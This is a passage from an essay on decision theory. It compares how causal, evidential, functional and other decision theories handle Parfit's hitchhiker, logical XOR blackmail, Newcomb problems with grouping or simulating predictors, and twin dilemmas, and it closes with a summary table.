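A CDT agent who is certain that the other two will match each other doesn't press. If neither of them presses, her press isn't enough to win the prize, and if both do, they win it without her. She would press if she thought there was more than a 0.1% chance that exactly one of them would, because her press could then win the prize. So she refuses only if she is nearly certain that the copies agree, which is also why she loses so much by refusing.

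### Parfit's hitchhiker

The positions differ more clearly in a problem from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A hitchhiker is stranded in the desert, and a driver will take her to town only if he predicts that she will pay him once she gets there. He predicts well, and she can't bind herself to pay. In *Operationalizing FDT*, the rescue is worth 1,000 to her and paying costs 1. She is now in town and must decide whether to pay.

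If she takes into account that she is in town, paying is worth 999 and refusing is worth 1,000, so she refuses. If she ignores that fact, deciding to pay makes the driver rescue her, which is worth 999, and deciding to refuse leaves her in the desert with nothing. If the driver is right only with probability *r*, paying is worth 999*r* and refusing is worth 1,000(1 − *r*), so she should pay whenever *r* exceeds 1,000/1,999, which is just above one half.

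Two separate steps are involved here. She can cut the arrows that lead into her decision or leave them in place. She can also forget what she has observed downstream of it or remember it. The combinations give these results:

| | Remembers downstream facts | Forgets downstream facts |
|---|---|---|
| Cuts the arrows into her decision | Refuses | Pays |
| Leaves the arrows in place | Refuses (this is EDT) | Pays |

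In this case, cutting arrows in the graph makes no difference, but forgetting the rescue does. Physical causation never requires forgetting, because the physical effects of an act lie in the agent's future and she hasn't observed them when she decides. On a logical graph, the rescue is downstream of what her algorithm does, yet she can see that it has already happened. So a realist who models logical causality on Pearl's *do* needs forgetting as an additional operation, and has to explain why the agent should ignore something she knows.

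An agent who commits early and one who forgets the facts downstream of her decision usually make the same choice, but not always. Suppose a predictor looks up a distant digit of pi. If it is even, he gives the agent $10,000, provided he predicts that she would pay him $100 if it were odd. The digit is odd, and he asks for the $100. Before she knew the digit, a commitment to pay was worth 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950, so an agent who committed early pays. But the digit isn't downstream of her decision, so an agent who forgets only downstream facts still knows that it is odd, and refuses. *Operationalizing FDT* accepts that its version of FDT pays in such cases only with a separate commitment.

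### A proof about dying

Cutting arrows does matter in logical XOR blackmail. Early in life, an agent finds a proof that either she will die soon or she will set fire to $10, but not both. She also finds that burning the money is not logically upstream of her death.

If dying soon is as bad as losing $1,000,000, an EDT agent, who conditions on her choice, burns the money. Given the proof, burning it means that she lives and loses $10, while keeping it means that she dies. If she instead treats her chance of dying as fixed, burning the money only makes her $10 poorer, whatever that chance is.

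*Operationalizing FDT* says that an agent who forgets downstream facts but leaves the incoming arrows in place burns the money, while one who also cuts the arrows keeps it. To see how this could happen, suppose a mathematical fact H is upstream of both her decision and her death. She burns the money and lives if H is true, and keeps it and dies if H is false. Before she knows whether H is true, she thinks both cases are equally likely.

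When she conditions on burning the money, she infers that H is true and that she will live. If she instead cuts the arrow from H to her decision and sets the decision to "burn", H and her death each still have a probability of 0.5.

The result depends on where the link comes from. If "exactly one is true" were downstream of both facts, like the full box in Drescher's problem with the digit of pi, forgetting downstream facts would erase the link, and an agent who cut nothing would keep the money too.

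Cutting also has a drawback, because the agent has to consider burning the money and dying anyway, which she has proved will not happen. With the termite letter, she only had to imagine that a letter didn't arrive.

The post lists several possible responses and doesn't settle on one. She might burn the $10 for evidential reasons. She might refuse because burning it doesn't logically cause her to live, or because she would have wanted to commit to refusing before she found the proof. Or she might reject the story, since it's hard to see how she could prove such a thing if no logical connection ran from burning the money to her death.

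This is the only one of these cases where an agent's choice depends on whether logical links have a direction as well as a strength, so it ought to be the realist's best example. But in the story, the agent simply knows the direction, and nobody has shown how she could discover it. Until someone does, rejecting the story seems the best response. Keeping the $10 wouldn't make her a realist either, because a deflationist can cut the same arrows as part of a decision procedure she likes.

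### How the predictor does it

Newcomb's problem usually leaves the predictor's method vague. Neal argues in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (2026) that this vagueness is why fifty-seven years of debate haven't settled the problem. He compares a predictor who sorts people into groups with one who simulates their thoughts.

A predictor of the first kind could exist today. If philosophy students usually take both boxes, he could leave box B empty for every one of them. This alone doesn't make a genuine Newcomb problem. In a story Neal criticizes, the only question a contestant has answered is whether she studies philosophy, and she knows how philosophy students choose. She can work out before deciding that the box is empty, so she learns nothing more from her choice.

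Neal therefore requires that, given her choice, nothing else she knows affects how likely the prediction is to be right. A new student might meet this condition if she thinks she is typical but has no idea what her classmates prefer. Her own choice is then evidence about theirs, and so about what is in the box. Under EDT, she should take one box even if the predictor is right only 60% of the time, because the expected value is $600,000 for one box and $401,000 for both. Neal thinks she should take both, because the predictor based his prediction on her group and her deliberation can't change that prediction.

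Neal argues that near-perfect predictions would require simulating a person's thoughts. If having a mind depends only on what a system does, not on what it is made of, the simulated person is conscious and can't tell that she is simulated. Her choice may then be the physical cause of what goes into the box. Suppose she thinks she has an even chance of being the simulation, and she wants the real participant to get the money. Taking one box gains $1,000,000 if she is simulated and costs $1,000 if she isn't, so on average it is worth $499,500 more than taking both. Neal concludes that even CDT recommends taking one box here. If the predictor runs several unreliable simulations, she may do best to choose at random.

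These verdicts match FDT's for a predictor who goes by eye color and for one who models the agent's reasoning. A causal theorist can therefore reach FDT's answers in both versions without logical causality. The same doubt about whether she is real or simulated might persuade a CDT hitchhiker to pay, if the driver predicts by simulating her arrival in town.

But this works only when there is a simulated person she might be. If a predictor could prove what she would do by analyzing her reasoning without running it, a CDT agent would again take both boxes, while an FDT agent would still take one. It also doesn't help with exact twins. The agent may not know which twin she is, but neither twin's choice physically affects the other room, so under CDT she defects either way. Neal recommends defecting in the ordinary prisoner's dilemma as well.

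The table shows what an agent does on each view. The entries for FDT assume that the agent cuts incoming arrows and forgets downstream facts. Drescher never discussed some of these cases, so his entry for the hitchhiker extends his reasoning about transparent boxes. Dai's agent revises only logical uncertainties when she supposes an output, and which group she belongs to isn't a logical uncertainty, so she probably takes both boxes when the predictor bases its prediction on her group.

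| View | Exact twins | Newcomb, predictor goes by group | Newcomb, predictor simulates her | Hitchhiker, once in town | Logical XOR blackmail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | Defects | Both boxes | One box if she may be the simulation, otherwise both | Refuses, unless she may be a simulation | Keeps the $10 |
| EDT | Cooperates | One box | One box | Refuses | Burns it |
| Drescher | Cooperates | Unclear | One box | Pays | Unclear |
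| Dai | Cooperates | Probably both boxes | One box | Pays | Burns it, unless she sets the proof aside |
| FDT | Cooperates | Both boxes | One box | Pays | Keeps the $10 |
| Commitment theory | Cooperates if she committed before the copying | Both boxes | One box if she committed before the prediction | Pays | Keeps the $10 if she committed before finding the proof |
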